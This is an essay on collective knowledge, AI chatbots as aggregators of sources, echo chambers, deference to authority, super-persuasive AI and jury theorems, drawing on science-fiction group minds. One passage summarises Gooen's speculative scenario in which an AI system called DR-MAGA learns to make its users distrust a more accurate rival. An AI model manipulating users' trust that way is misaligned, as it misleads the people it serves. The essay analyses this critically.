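Gilligan told Esquire that if everyone suddenly became telepathic, he thinks they would kill each other and the world would end within half an hour. The virus in the story therefore had to make people content as well as link them. Linking minds doesn't by itself produce a single coherent mind, because something has to deal with the conflicts between them. List and Pettit's theorem is a more exact version of this point. The virus removes conflict by changing the people, whereas an AI developer can make a chatbot's answers more consistent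 while the people who wrote its training text go on disagreeing.

### A drone who learns to say "I"

The Borg of *Star Trek* are part-machine beings, linked in a single Collective, who take over other species by force to acquire their knowledge and technology. In the episode "I, Borg" (1992), the crew of the *Enterprise* find an injured drone who has lost contact with the Collective. They plan to put an unsolvable geometric problem into his mind and send him back, expecting the problem to spread and disable the whole Collective. But the ship's engineer names him Hugh and befriends him, and Hugh begins to say "I" instead of "we". The captain abandons the plan. Hugh decides to return anyway, because the Borg will come looking for him, and the captain hopes that Hugh's sense of being an individual will spread instead.

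Hugh comes to disagree with the Collective only after he loses his link to it and spends time among people who argue with him. The captain's hope depends on the same route that the weapon would have used. If whatever one drone brings back spreads to the rest, destructive ideas will spread as well as good ones.

The sequel, "Descent" (1993), is discouraging. Hugh's individuality spreads to other drones on his ship, but they have no experience of making decisions and can no longer work together. They end up following Lore, a malicious android who offers them a purpose. A single dissenter with a good idea is probably not enough for dissent from within to work. The other members also need practice in weighing ideas, and the Collective has never given them any.

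### How many members a mind can hold

Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) varies the size of the group. Its Tines are dog-like creatures that aren't very intelligent alone. A pack of about four to eight makes one person, whose members exchange thoughts as high-pitched sound. A pack can lose a member and gain another while remaining roughly the same person, though each newcomer affects its character. If too many join, the sounds interfere and the pack can't think clearly. Packs have to keep their distance from one another for the same reason. The number of pairs that could exchange sounds rises from 6 with four members to 28 with eight and 4,950 with a hundred, which helps explain why a crowd would be a problem.

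This limit comes from the way the Tines are connected, and it doesn't carry over to training a language model. The people who wrote the training text aren't all talking at once, so adding another million of them doesn't drown out the rest in the same way, and developers have generally got better models from more text. The limit applies better to a committee whose members all try to follow everything the others say. But because the limit stops any pack from absorbing all its neighbours, the Tines always have another mind nearby that may have noticed a mistake, which the Others in *Pluribus* have lost.

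### Knowledge in one place, judgement in another

In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation's Edge* (1982), the people, animals, plants and rocks of a planet called Gaia share one consciousness, though the humans keep their own personalities. Three powers could decide the galaxy's future: the First Foundation, a state with advanced technology and warships; the Second Foundation, a secret order that steers history by influencing minds; and Gaia, which would extend its shared consciousness to the whole galaxy. Gaia leaves the choice to Golan Trevize, a First Foundation politician with a gift for reaching the right conclusion from too little evidence, and he chooses Gaia's plan.

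Gaia has far more information than Trevize, yet it relies on his judgement. Gaia is itself one of the options, and any good judge on the planet is part of Gaia. Developers have a similar reason to be careful when they use one language model to grade another that learned from much the same text, because the grader may share the faults it is supposed to find.

Asimov can stipulate that Trevize has good judgement, but anyone else would have to infer it from his record. A perfect record is weaker evidence of judgement when someone searched a large population to find it. Suppose a billion people each guess the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. Each has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting them all right, so around 950 people will have perfect records by luck alone. If Gaia had picked Trevize out of a whole galaxy for his record, it should have tested him again on new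 questions before trusting him with the galaxy's future.

Trevize can't explain his decision either. In the sequel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he is unhappy with it and sets out to discover why it was right. The reason he eventually finds is that the science the Foundations use to predict history assumes humans are the only intelligent species, and a divided galaxy would be vulnerable if another species arrived from outside. Until then, he is a reliable source who can't access the grounds for his own judgment, which is close to Hila's description of a language model. The usual roles are reversed, since a vast pooled mind trusts a human whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Finding the reason is worthwhile even if the decision was already right, because Trevize can then tell what would make it wrong.

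Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953) separates knowledge from conscience. A few outcasts with strange abilities form a single organism, which Sturgeon calls Homo gestalt. Lone, its first head, can read and control minds, Janie can move objects by thought, and a pair of twins can teleport. Baby, an infant who never grows up, can work out the answer to almost anything the others ask him, but he doesn't choose the questions. When Lone asks how to stop a neighbour's truck from getting stuck in the mud, Baby designs a device that cancels gravity. It is a major invention, but Lone fits it to the truck because that was the problem he had asked about.

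After Lone dies, an angry boy called Gerry takes his place. Gerry murders the woman who has taken the children in, and he later drives an engineer named Hip Barrows to a breakdown after Hip finds the gravity device. The group's information is as good as it was under Lone, and Baby could presumably have told Gerry that most people think murder is wrong, but Gerry doesn't care. Training text also contains a great deal about what people consider right and wrong, but a model that can report these views won't necessarily act on them, so developers tune it to refuse some requests.

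Janie helps Hip recover, and he confronts Gerry. Hip argues that ordinary morality is a society's way of protecting its members, which means little to Gerry because he knows of no society of beings like himself. Gerry needs a different reason for restraint, based on what he owes to the humans he came from and to those who will come after him. Hip gets the chance to kill Gerry but spares him. Gerry feels ashamed, and Hip joins the group as its conscience. Other such groups then reveal themselves and welcome Gerry. Sturgeon thus supplies the missing judgement first through a new member and then through a community of equals that could object if Gerry went wrong again.

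Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982) raises the question of whether a group needs judgement most of the time. Two human scientists visit an asteroid where unintelligent, insect-like creatures live in a nest. They hope to control the creatures by copying their chemical signals and to breed a colony that will work for humans. Their experiments upset the nest's chemistry, and its queen lays an egg that grows into an intelligent creature with memories inherited from many species. This creature, which calls itself Swarm, explains that its kind is produced only when intelligent visitors threaten the nest.

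Fifteen other intelligent species have already invaded the nest. It absorbed the invaders and bred from them, so that it would have loyal members of each species to fight any later visitors of the same kind. Over the generations, their descendants lost their intelligence. According to Swarm, intelligent species disappear within a few thousand years, while the nest survives.

The nest keeps its knowledge in storage and grows a mind to use it only in emergencies. This saves resources, but it works only if the nest notices the emergency. The nest ignores the scientists at first, and if their chemicals had been a better imitation, it might never have produced Swarm. People who accept a chatbot's routine answers and consult an expert only when something looks wrong run a similar risk, because a well-written false answer may not look wrong. Swarm's case against intelligence is also weaker than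 it sounds. Swarm admits that it doesn't know what happened to the vanished species, which may have turned into something it can't understand. Its argument also judges intelligence by survival, which is too low a standard for people who also want true beliefs.

### Comparison with AI aggregators

The table sets these group minds beside an AI aggregator.

| | Do the sources still think for themselves? | Live link or dated copy? | One mind or several? | Where can dissent come from? | Can anyone leave? |
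|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pluribus* | No | Live | One | Thirteen immune people | No known way back |
| The Borg | No | Live | One | A drone who has lost the link | Yes, if the link breaks |
| Tines | Very little | Live, within earshot | Many packs | Other packs | Yes, but the pack changes |
| Gaia | Partly | Live | One, with outside rivals | Trevize, an outsider | Members can travel but stay linked |
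| Homo gestalt | Yes | Live | Several, it turns out | Janie and Hip | Janie lives apart for a time |
| "Swarm" | No | Inherited memory | One nest | Visitors, until it absorbs them | No |
| AI aggregator | Yes | Dated copy, plus retrieved pages | Several competitors | Writers, users, rival developers | Users can; writers only in part |

The biggest difference is that the people whose writing an aggregator pools can still think independently. A doctor whose article is in the training text can still examine patients, decide it was wrong and publish a correction. Nobody in *Pluribus* can do this after joining, so pooling what people have written is not in itself a reason to fear a world with no independent minds. That fear would be more realistic if most writers began to take their views from chatbots, which depends on how people use them.

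An aggregator's knowledge of its sources is also less current than the Others' knowledge of one another. The nearest parallel in *Pluribus* is Carol's wife, Helen, who dies during the outbreak but whose memories the Others keep. They can repeat what Helen thought, but she can never add to it or correct it. A trained model's record of living writers is similarly fixed until its developer trains it again. Retrieval helps because it can find what a writer published yesterday, but it can find her change of mind only if she has published it and the search engine returns it.

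ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete, so a user who doubts one can ask another. This makes them look more like the Tines than the Borg. However, their training text overlaps, as Marchal and colleagues pointed out, so they resemble packs that share several members.

Disagreeing openly with an AI system is easier than dissenting in most of these stories, but it may have less effect. Carol can bring the Others to a halt by shouting at them. A scientist who disputes a chatbot's answer is free to publish her evidence, but the next million users may still get the same answer. In that respect the stories make dissent too powerful, perhaps because it is hard to write about a protagonist whom everyone can safely ignore.

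A website's owner can ask AI companies' programs not to copy the site, but this doesn't remove what a finished model has already learned from it. Carol has a similar problem when she demands that the Others forget Helen, because she can't check whether they have.

Readers can stop using chatbots, but the immune characters can't manage without the Others. Gerlsbeck Premet points out that Carol's independence depends on supermarkets and city lights that the Others keep running for her. Manousos, another of the immune, refuses all their help, injures himself badly while crossing a jungle alone, and survives only because they rescue him. A reader who avoids chatbots faces no such danger, though a chatbot may have written some of the news articles she reads instead.

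## Arguments about whether a persuasive view can escape challenge

Someone who disagrees with a popular view can usually say so, but changing other people's minds is harder. Suppose chatbots say that a common sleeping pill is safe to take for years, and most people believe them, but the pill slowly damages memory. The false belief could persist in four ways, each detectable by a different observation.

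| How the belief survives | In the pill example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds the contrary evidence any more | Doctors stop testing patients' memory, and hospitals throw away old case notes | No specialist can state the case against the pill, and belief falls once somebody finds the old notes |
| People hear dissent but have discounted it in advance | Researchers report the damage, but readers already think rival drug companies pay for such reports | Readers can repeat the finding accurately without becoming less confident, though it moves them when a friend reports it |
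| Dissenters always lose the argument | Researchers debate the pill's defenders, who have better AI help, and audiences side with the defenders | The same defenders also win when an experimenter assigns them the opposite side |
| Corrections have to pass through the system that spread the view | Patients hear about research only from chatbots, which leave the finding out | People who read the finding directly change their minds, but it doesn't appear in the chatbots' answers |

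True beliefs also win debates and outlast their critics, so several of these observations would be harmless if the pill were safe. They suggest a problem only when there is separate evidence of harm, such as patients' scores on memory tests. Philosophers can work out what conditions would let a belief survive in each way, but they can't establish by argument that real readers and chatbots meet those conditions.

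### Missing voices and distrusted voices

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. For example, someone whose friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics would hear a lot about new opera but could miss their country's slide into fascism. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. Members have to share certain core beliefs, including reasons why outsiders don't deserve trust. Hearing the missing voices can burst a bubble, but members of an echo chamber may have already heard those voices many times and distrust them.

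Some media researchers have argued that echo chambers are rare because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles. Likewise, a list of the pages a chatbot cites can show which sources the chatbot omits, but not whether users believe the ones it includes.

A chatbot that leaves out a minority opinion creates a bubble that a follow-up question may burst. The chatbot has no membership test, so it isn't an echo chamber by itself, although it can repeat other people's reasons for distrusting a source. Users can also pick a chatbot because it agrees with them. In Nguyen's example, someone chooses which peers to trust because they all believe in the Paleo diet. Their agreement should then count for much less, even if each of them reached it independently.

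Echo chambers can also teach their members to expect disagreement. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will therefore call it a cult. When outsiders do, the followers hear what they were told to expect. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a sleeping pill is safe. She thinks a study reporting harm would appear with probability 95% if the pill were harmful, but only 20% if it were safe. Reading such a study should lower her confidence to 46%. Now suppose a chatbot has persuaded her that rival companies would produce such a study even if the pill were safe, so she puts its probability at 95% either way. Her confidence should then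 stay at 80%. If it does, she has updated correctly, and any mistake is in her beliefs about the rival companies.

Nguyen adds that a successful prediction gives followers some reason to trust the leader more, but this is true only if outsiders would have been less likely to scoff had he been wrong. People scoff at stories about Martian ghosts whether or not the ghosts exist, so correctly predicting their scorn should not make followers trust him more, though it may.

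The same formula limits how immune a view can be to evidence. If someone isn't already certain of a view, some possible observation would lower their confidence in it, unless every observation is exactly as likely if the view is true as if it is false. A view that meets this condition has no consequences that anyone could check. "The pill is safe" does have such consequences, so its defenders have to discredit the people who report the results.

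Members of an online forum claimed that a pizza restaurant was the site of a child sex trafficking ring, and one of them, Edgar Welch, went there with an assault rifle to investigate. Once satisfied that it held no child slaves, he surrendered to the police. Other members took his report as evidence that he was a paid actor. Their distrust of outsiders led them to dismiss Welch's testimony, but it had not stopped him from checking the theory himself and rejecting it. Few people can check a drug's long-term effects by direct observation, so beliefs about drugs are easier to protect from challenge.

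Nguyen thinks people can belong to an echo chamber without being lazy or gullible. A teenager whose parents belong to one might investigate every outside source, judge each by what she already believes, and reject them all. She would probably have reached different conclusions if she had met the same evidence in a different order, yet the order shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. To undo the order's influence, she would have to suspend her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again with provisional trust in everyone. Nguyen calls this a social epistemic reboot and admits that the teenager would have little reason to attempt one.

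Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a neo-Nazi leader, did something similar over several years, after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned his trust. Nguyen concludes that repairing trust must come before presenting facts, and that exposure alone will be useless or worse. This is probably too strong, since people's belief in conspiracy theories falls after an AI presents evidence, even when they know it is trying to persuade them (*Just the Facts* (2026)). But many people who believe a conspiracy theory don't belong to an echo chamber.

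### Letting an authority's belief replace one's own reasons

A source's mistakes can also escape challenge because people trust the source too completely. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when you learn what an epistemic authority believes, you should adopt the belief and let it replace all your own reasons on the question. She calls this preemption, a term Begby uses instead for discrediting other people's testimony. According to *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), she meant to extend Joseph Raz's argument for political authority. On that kind of account, drivers are supposed to obey a speed limit without weighing it against their hurry.

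Deferring to someone more knowledgeable can make people more accurate. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about drugs correctly, a patient answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right six times out of seven (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). A patient who overrules her whenever he finds his own reasons convincing will be wrong more often than one who defers to her.

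But his own reasons still carry information. The doctor is right 93% of the time when he would have reached her answer himself, and 86% of the time when he wouldn't. If he ignores his reasons, he gets the best available answers but is 90% confident in all of them, whether or not he would have agreed. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger also says he thinks preemption causes particular trouble when someone already shares the authority's belief, perhaps for the same reasons.

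Other people also lose a way to judge the doctor's answer. If a hundred such patients think for themselves, about 60 will object when she is wrong and about 40 when she is right, so the number of objections is evidence about her answer. If all hundred replace their reasons with her belief, nobody objects in either case. The patients could preserve this evidence by following her advice while still telling others what they would have concluded alone.

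Deference is also hard to defend when an authority says something absurd. Most philosophers think that if a trusted expert tells you something obviously false, you have an excellent reason to doubt her expertise. According to *Preemptive Authority*, Zagzebski agrees, so she needs to explain how reasons that people have set aside can still count against the authority. If they can't, nothing the authority says can discredit it, and a false view that it endorses is safe from challenge.

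Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that no general policy will do, so people should neither always add an authority's belief to their own reasons nor always replace those reasons with it (preemption). Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and argues that this doesn't leave people helpless against authorities who exploit them.

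The exceptions matter a great deal for chatbots. Most people know their doctor isn't an authority on tax law, but a chatbot answers questions about tax, drugs and capital cities in the same confident tone. A user who has seen it name a hundred capital cities correctly has learned little about how reliable its answers about drugs are. Even if preemption is right about real authorities, it could be bad advice for someone who can't tell when they are dealing with one.

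### When persuasion stops being a sign of truth

Ari Deller argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) that AI could weaken arguments themselves as a source of knowledge. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will become far more persuasive than people, partly because people can tell when an answer has persuaded them, which gives developers something to optimise.
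2. The systems won't become equally truthful, because on many questions people can't tell which answers are true.
3. They will therefore produce persuasive arguments for any conclusion, and a large share of the persuasive arguments in circulation will have false conclusions or give bad reasons.
4. The fact that an argument is persuasive will then no longer be a good sign that it is a good argument.
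5. So people who believe something because an argument persuaded them won't know it, even if it happens to be true.

The last step depends on what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, information that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, you can no longer judge the wall's colour by looking, though it may still be red.

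Deller compares arguments with diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, until manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, which passes the same test. Suppose that 100 diamonds and 2 fakes pass the test, so a stone that passes is a diamond 98% of the time. If 300 moissanites then enter the market, the figure falls to about 25%. Passing the test becomes much weaker evidence that a stone is a diamond, even though the test itself hasn't changed. Deller's point differs from the old sceptical one that any argument might mislead us.

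The first step has some support. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems it tested were more persuasive than debating champions and professional canvassers. The second step is less certain. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* cites experiments in which presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy tested. If facts persuade best, a persuasive system has some incentive to supply them, though it could also select them misleadingly or invent them.

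McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts much of Deller's conclusion but thinks the danger is the quantity of arguments. If an AI system can argue about as well as a good human writer, at almost no cost, on every side of every question, nobody can examine more than a tiny fraction of what it produces. McKenna points out that moissanite only had to pass the test for diamonds as well as a diamond does to spoil the test by flooding the market. Intellectuals also argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad. McKenna suspects that Deller can avoid dismissing intellectuals too only by appealing to how slowly they write.

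An advantage of McKenna's argument is that it doesn't depend on a forecast about future systems. But quantity alone doesn't lower the share of good arguments. If half the arguments on a question are bad, and AI multiplies both halves by a thousand, half are still bad. In the moissanite example, the harm came from a change in the proportion. McKenna's argument works better as a claim about scrutiny. When arguments were scarce, critics could examine the prominent ones and warn readers about the worst, but they can't do this for a million arguments. The share of good arguments could also fall if it used to be harder to write a persuasive case for a falsehood than for a truth, and AI has made both easy.

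Deller's conclusion also applies to the entrenched view. Suppose defenders of the sleeping pill's safety have won every debate because they had super-persuasive AI. If persuasiveness is no longer a sign of a good argument, those victories don't justify believing that the pill is safe. So in such a world, winning arguments can't by itself make a view both justified and unanswerable.

People can keep a belief after losing their justification for it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that telling readers AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive. However, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who suspect AI involvement are more critical of the arguments.

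The critics' arguments lose their force too. If neither side's eloquence counts, people should rely on evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as patients' memory tests, and suspend judgement where they have none. In practice, a stalemate favours existing beliefs, because doctors will go on prescribing the pill while the question is open. Someone who learned about the pill from a textbook may also not know that the author accepted an AI system's argument.

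The defenders can also exploit Deller's argument by dismissing every criticism as clever AI text while not applying the same suspicion to their own case. Their audience then discounts criticism before hearing it, much as the cult leader's followers do, and for a reason that is partly true.

### Rival AI systems or a single consensus

People may also choose an AI system that takes their side. Gooen (2025) imagines this in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction. In his scenario for 2028, Donald Trump's supporters use a system called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. A few academics and hedge funds use DR-BAYSIAN, which is the most accurate but also slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. DR-MAGA learns to make its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

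People then let their systems bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its advantage shrinks as all the systems come to agree on precise questions about the near future. It also shrinks because the losing systems develop worldviews on which the bets are invalid or unimportant, and others that are very hard to test. A race for undecided people follows, because a dollar spent on them achieves more than one spent on committed believers. Eventually most people rely permanently on one system and hand it more and more of their decisions. Gooen calls this epistemic lock-in. Formal models use the term more narrowly, to mean that new evidence no longer changes a shared false belief.

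A society with a single consensus would fail differently from Gooen's world, where people keep and voice the evidence against each view but its holders don't trust them. When two groups' views conflict, at least one must be wrong, but an outsider can see the conflict and investigate it. A single consensus could be right, but if it were wrong, there might be nobody left who knew the evidence against it, or no way to publish that evidence except through the systems that spread the mistake. Companies could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models, as Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports from the Hackenburg paper.

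Observers could also distinguish the two outcomes by comparing rival systems' answers. If Gooen is right, the systems will give similar answers about next month's inflation but increasingly different answers about what caused it. A drift towards one consensus would make their answers to both questions more alike.

Gooen doesn't explain why the losing systems' excuses would work for so long. A claim about 2040 is hard to test in 2028 but can be tested once 2040 arrives. A system can avoid being shown wrong indefinitely only if it never makes dated predictions, and some of its users might notice that. His sketch is more plausible for what Nguyen calls cognitive islands, subjects such as morality and art where there may be no empirical way to check who the experts are. Gooen leaves open how much of an advantage honest systems will have in persuading people.

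### Cheaper checking

Optimists argue that AI can also make it much easier to find out who is right. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes hypothetical tools that trace any claim to its origin, show a speaker's record of accuracy, and highlight persuasive but misleading wording. Such tools could make lying riskier and honesty more attractive. They would help with lost evidence by finding the old case notes, and with discounted dissent by letting a reader check whether a rival company really paid for a study. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* similarly attributes AI's ability to correct false beliefs to its assembling the evidence.

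Whether a persuasive view can escape challenge depends on how much work it takes to check claims compared with producing them. Suppose fact-checkers have time to examine 5 of every 100 claims. If AI makes each check twenty times faster, they can examine all 100, but if it also leads people to publish twenty times as many claims, they are back to 5%. Tracing claims to their sources can increase the share they cover. If 65 pages rewrite one press release, a tool that discovers this lets the checker examine one document instead of 65. Forethought also thinks tracing helps those who check claims more than those who try to mislead, because a claim's history is hard to fake, whereas politicians can respond to alerts about their wording by using subtler language.

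Forethought's later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. People would still have to use them and trust them to the right degree. A checking tool that learned from the same text as the chatbot could repeat its mistakes, and a group like DR-MAGA's users could reject a good tool. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* therefore treats appropriate trust and capability as separate problems, and suggests an independent organisation to test how truthful popular AI systems are.

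Forethought thinks that things could get much better or much worse, because several feedback loops amplify early changes in either direction. Good reasoning tools help people recognise and build better ones, while people with bad tools can't easily tell that their tools are bad. Models' output becomes training data for later models. Early systems also shape what users expect, and so what developers can sell. An imperfect system that people trust early could be hard to replace with a better one.

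Distorting what a whole society believes has always taken many willing helpers, and it tends to provoke opposition as it gets worse. People also learn to distrust bad sources and create new ways of checking claims. Forethought worries that AI will weaken these safeguards by replacing the helpers and by changing the flow of information faster than people can adapt. Evidence from the world also limits distortion, because patients who take the sleeping pill will keep forgetting things whatever chatbots say. But each patient will notice only their own memory problems, so someone has to put the cases together.

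## Theorems on many sources and good judgement

Suppose 101 doctors vote on whether a sleeping pill damages memory. Each has seen different patients and has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, although no doctor has learned anything from the others. If each doctor has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

These figures follow from the same mathematics as a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It covers majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions:

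- Independence: whether some voters are right tells us nothing about whether the others are.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

If both conditions hold, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. With three doctors who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles close to 60%, which is a majority. If voters are less accurate, it takes more of them to make the majority reliable. When each is right 51% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only 58% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98%.

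So the theorem supports using more sources only on questions where a typical source is right more than half the time. If most writers repeat a myth about food poisoning, a system that sides with the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as it draws on more writers.

### Unequal voters

Real sources differ in competence, and adding weak ones can make a majority vote worse. Suppose two doctors who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. A majority vote among the weaker doctors alone would need about forty of them to match the ablest doctor's accuracy.

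This happens because a majority vote gives the three doctors equal weight. By Bayes' rule, the better doctor's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her answer, and each other doctor's opinion multiplies the odds in favour of his by 1.5. Five of them who all disagree with her produce odds of only 7.6 to 1, too low to overrule her, but six produce 11.4 to 1. Extra sources do harm only when they get too much weight, so someone who knew the doctors' records and weighted their votes accordingly would never lose accuracy, on average, by hearing another opinion.

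This has caused problems for political arguments based on the theorem. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, uses a result called "Numbers Trump Ability" in her defence of democracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the result depends heavily on ability and, properly applied, would support a version of epistocracy, or rule by a competent few. The philosopher David Estlund instead objects to epistocracy on the grounds that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt. His objection has less force against ranking chatbots or medical websites, because anyone can test them on questions with known answers, and a website has no right to an equal vote.

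### Shared evidence

Voters can violate the independence condition without speaking to one another. If all 101 doctors read the same flawed drug trial, learning that one of them is wrong should make us expect more of the others to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other influences that voters may share, such as a method, a set of concepts, or a hot and noisy room.

Even occasional copying can make a majority vote much less accurate. In one standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose the leader and the 100 other doctors would each be right 60% of the time by themselves. If the others copy the leader 10% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time instead of 98%. If they copy 30% of the time, it is right about 62% of the time, barely more often than the leader alone. Once they copy more than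 one time in six, adding more followers can't correct the vote when the leader is wrong, because each follower is then right less than half the time.

The theorem's independence condition is plausible only if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, but doing so makes its competence condition implausible. Suppose we try to repair the theorem by applying it separately to each possible body of evidence. Once we hold the flawed trial fixed, the doctors' remaining errors may well be independent. But if the trial is misleading, most doctors who rely on it will be wrong, so the competence condition fails.

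Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore weaken the competence condition. Voters may do worse than chance on some bodies of evidence, as long as, for any given margin, they beat chance by that margin at least as often as they fall short by it. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence points to the right answer, plus half the probability that it points to neither answer.

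Suppose that on 80% of medical questions the published evidence is helpful and each writer is right 70% of the time, while on the other 20% it is misleading and each writer is right 30% of the time. A typical writer is right 62% of the time. The majority of 101 writers is right 80% of the time, and so is the majority of a million. An aggregator that drew on all million writers would be much better than a typical writer, but it could improve further only through better drug trials or by recognizing which existing trials are misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a similar lesson for democracy, where deliberation and education would seem unnecessary if large crowds were infallible.

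### Averaging numerical guesses

Many questions ask for a number, such as how many patients in a thousand will suffer a side effect. For such questions, the squared error of the average guess exactly equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses lie 25, 5 and 20 away from their mean, and the squares of those distances average 350. The identity gives 375 − 350 = 25.

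It holds for any guesses, whether or not the guessers are competent or independent. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. In this example the average guess also beats the best guesser, whose squared error is 100, but it won't always do so.

Diversity and individual accuracy have equal weight in the identity, but a guess that increases the variance usually changes the average squared error too. If the middle person guesses 170 instead of 110, the variance rises from 350 to 1,350, and the average squared error rises from 375 to 1,975. The mean becomes 125, and its squared error rises from 25 to 625. A very diverse group can therefore still be badly wrong, whereas the average must be accurate if every member is.

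Varied guesses help most when they fall on both sides of the truth. If the true value is 100 and three people guess 110, 115 and 135, their mean is off by 20, which is also their average individual error. Averaging can't remove the error they share, because all three guesses are too high.

### What a thousand correlated sources are worth

Statisticians measure shared error with a correlation, r, which is 0 if two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together by the same amount. Suppose each of n sources has the same error variance, no common bias, and correlation r with every other source. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

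n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. A thousand sources with r = 0.1 are worth about ten.

Each source's error has two parts, one that all the sources share and one of its own. If the error variance is 100 and the correlation between sources' errors is r = 0.1, the shared part has variance 10 and the private part has variance 90. Averaging n sources divides only the private variance by n, so the average has variance 10 + 90/n. This is 19 with ten sources and 10.9 with a hundred, and it never falls below 10 however many sources are added.

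The table gives the number of independent sources that a crowd is worth.

| Correlation of errors | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.1 between sources would be hard to notice in everyday life, but it means that the last 900 of a thousand sources add almost nothing to the first 100. Halving the correlation helps more than multiplying the number of sources by ten.

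Sometimes a careful reader can do this by spotting copies. Take the hundred web pages from earlier, 65 of which rewrite one press release, and suppose that each page gives an estimate of the same quantity and that the other 35 are independent. An equal average of all hundred pages is only as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent sources, because the press release gets 65% of the weight. Counting the release once gives an average of 36 independent sources, which reduces the error variance by a factor of about 15. The reader gets this improvement without any new information, by correctly judging that the 65 pages are one source.

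### A crowd against one judge

Suppose again that each source has an error variance of 100 and that r = 0.1. One judge with an error variance of 9 is more accurate than the average of any number of such sources, because the average's error variance can't fall below 10. If r is 0.05 instead, the limit is 5, and the average of only 24 sources is more accurate than the judge. So whether many sources or one good judge is more accurate can depend on a difference in correlation that nobody could estimate by intuition.

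Combining the judge's estimate with the crowd's could be better still. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of her estimate and that of a very large crowd with r = 0.1 has a variance of about 4.75, roughly half that of either alone. The gain shrinks if she formed her opinion by reading the same sources, and it disappears once her error and the crowd's have a covariance of 9, which is a correlation of about 0.95. An expert who disagrees with a chatbot is therefore more useful to its users if she has examined patients than if she has read the same web pages more carefully.

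### "Diversity trumps ability"

The best-known theorem in favour of diversity is about searching for solutions rather than averaging guesses. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, consider an organisation that tests a thousand applicants to hire twenty. They give conditions under which twenty applicants picked at random would do better than the twenty highest scorers. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gain to how different people's tools combine, not to their errors cancelling out.

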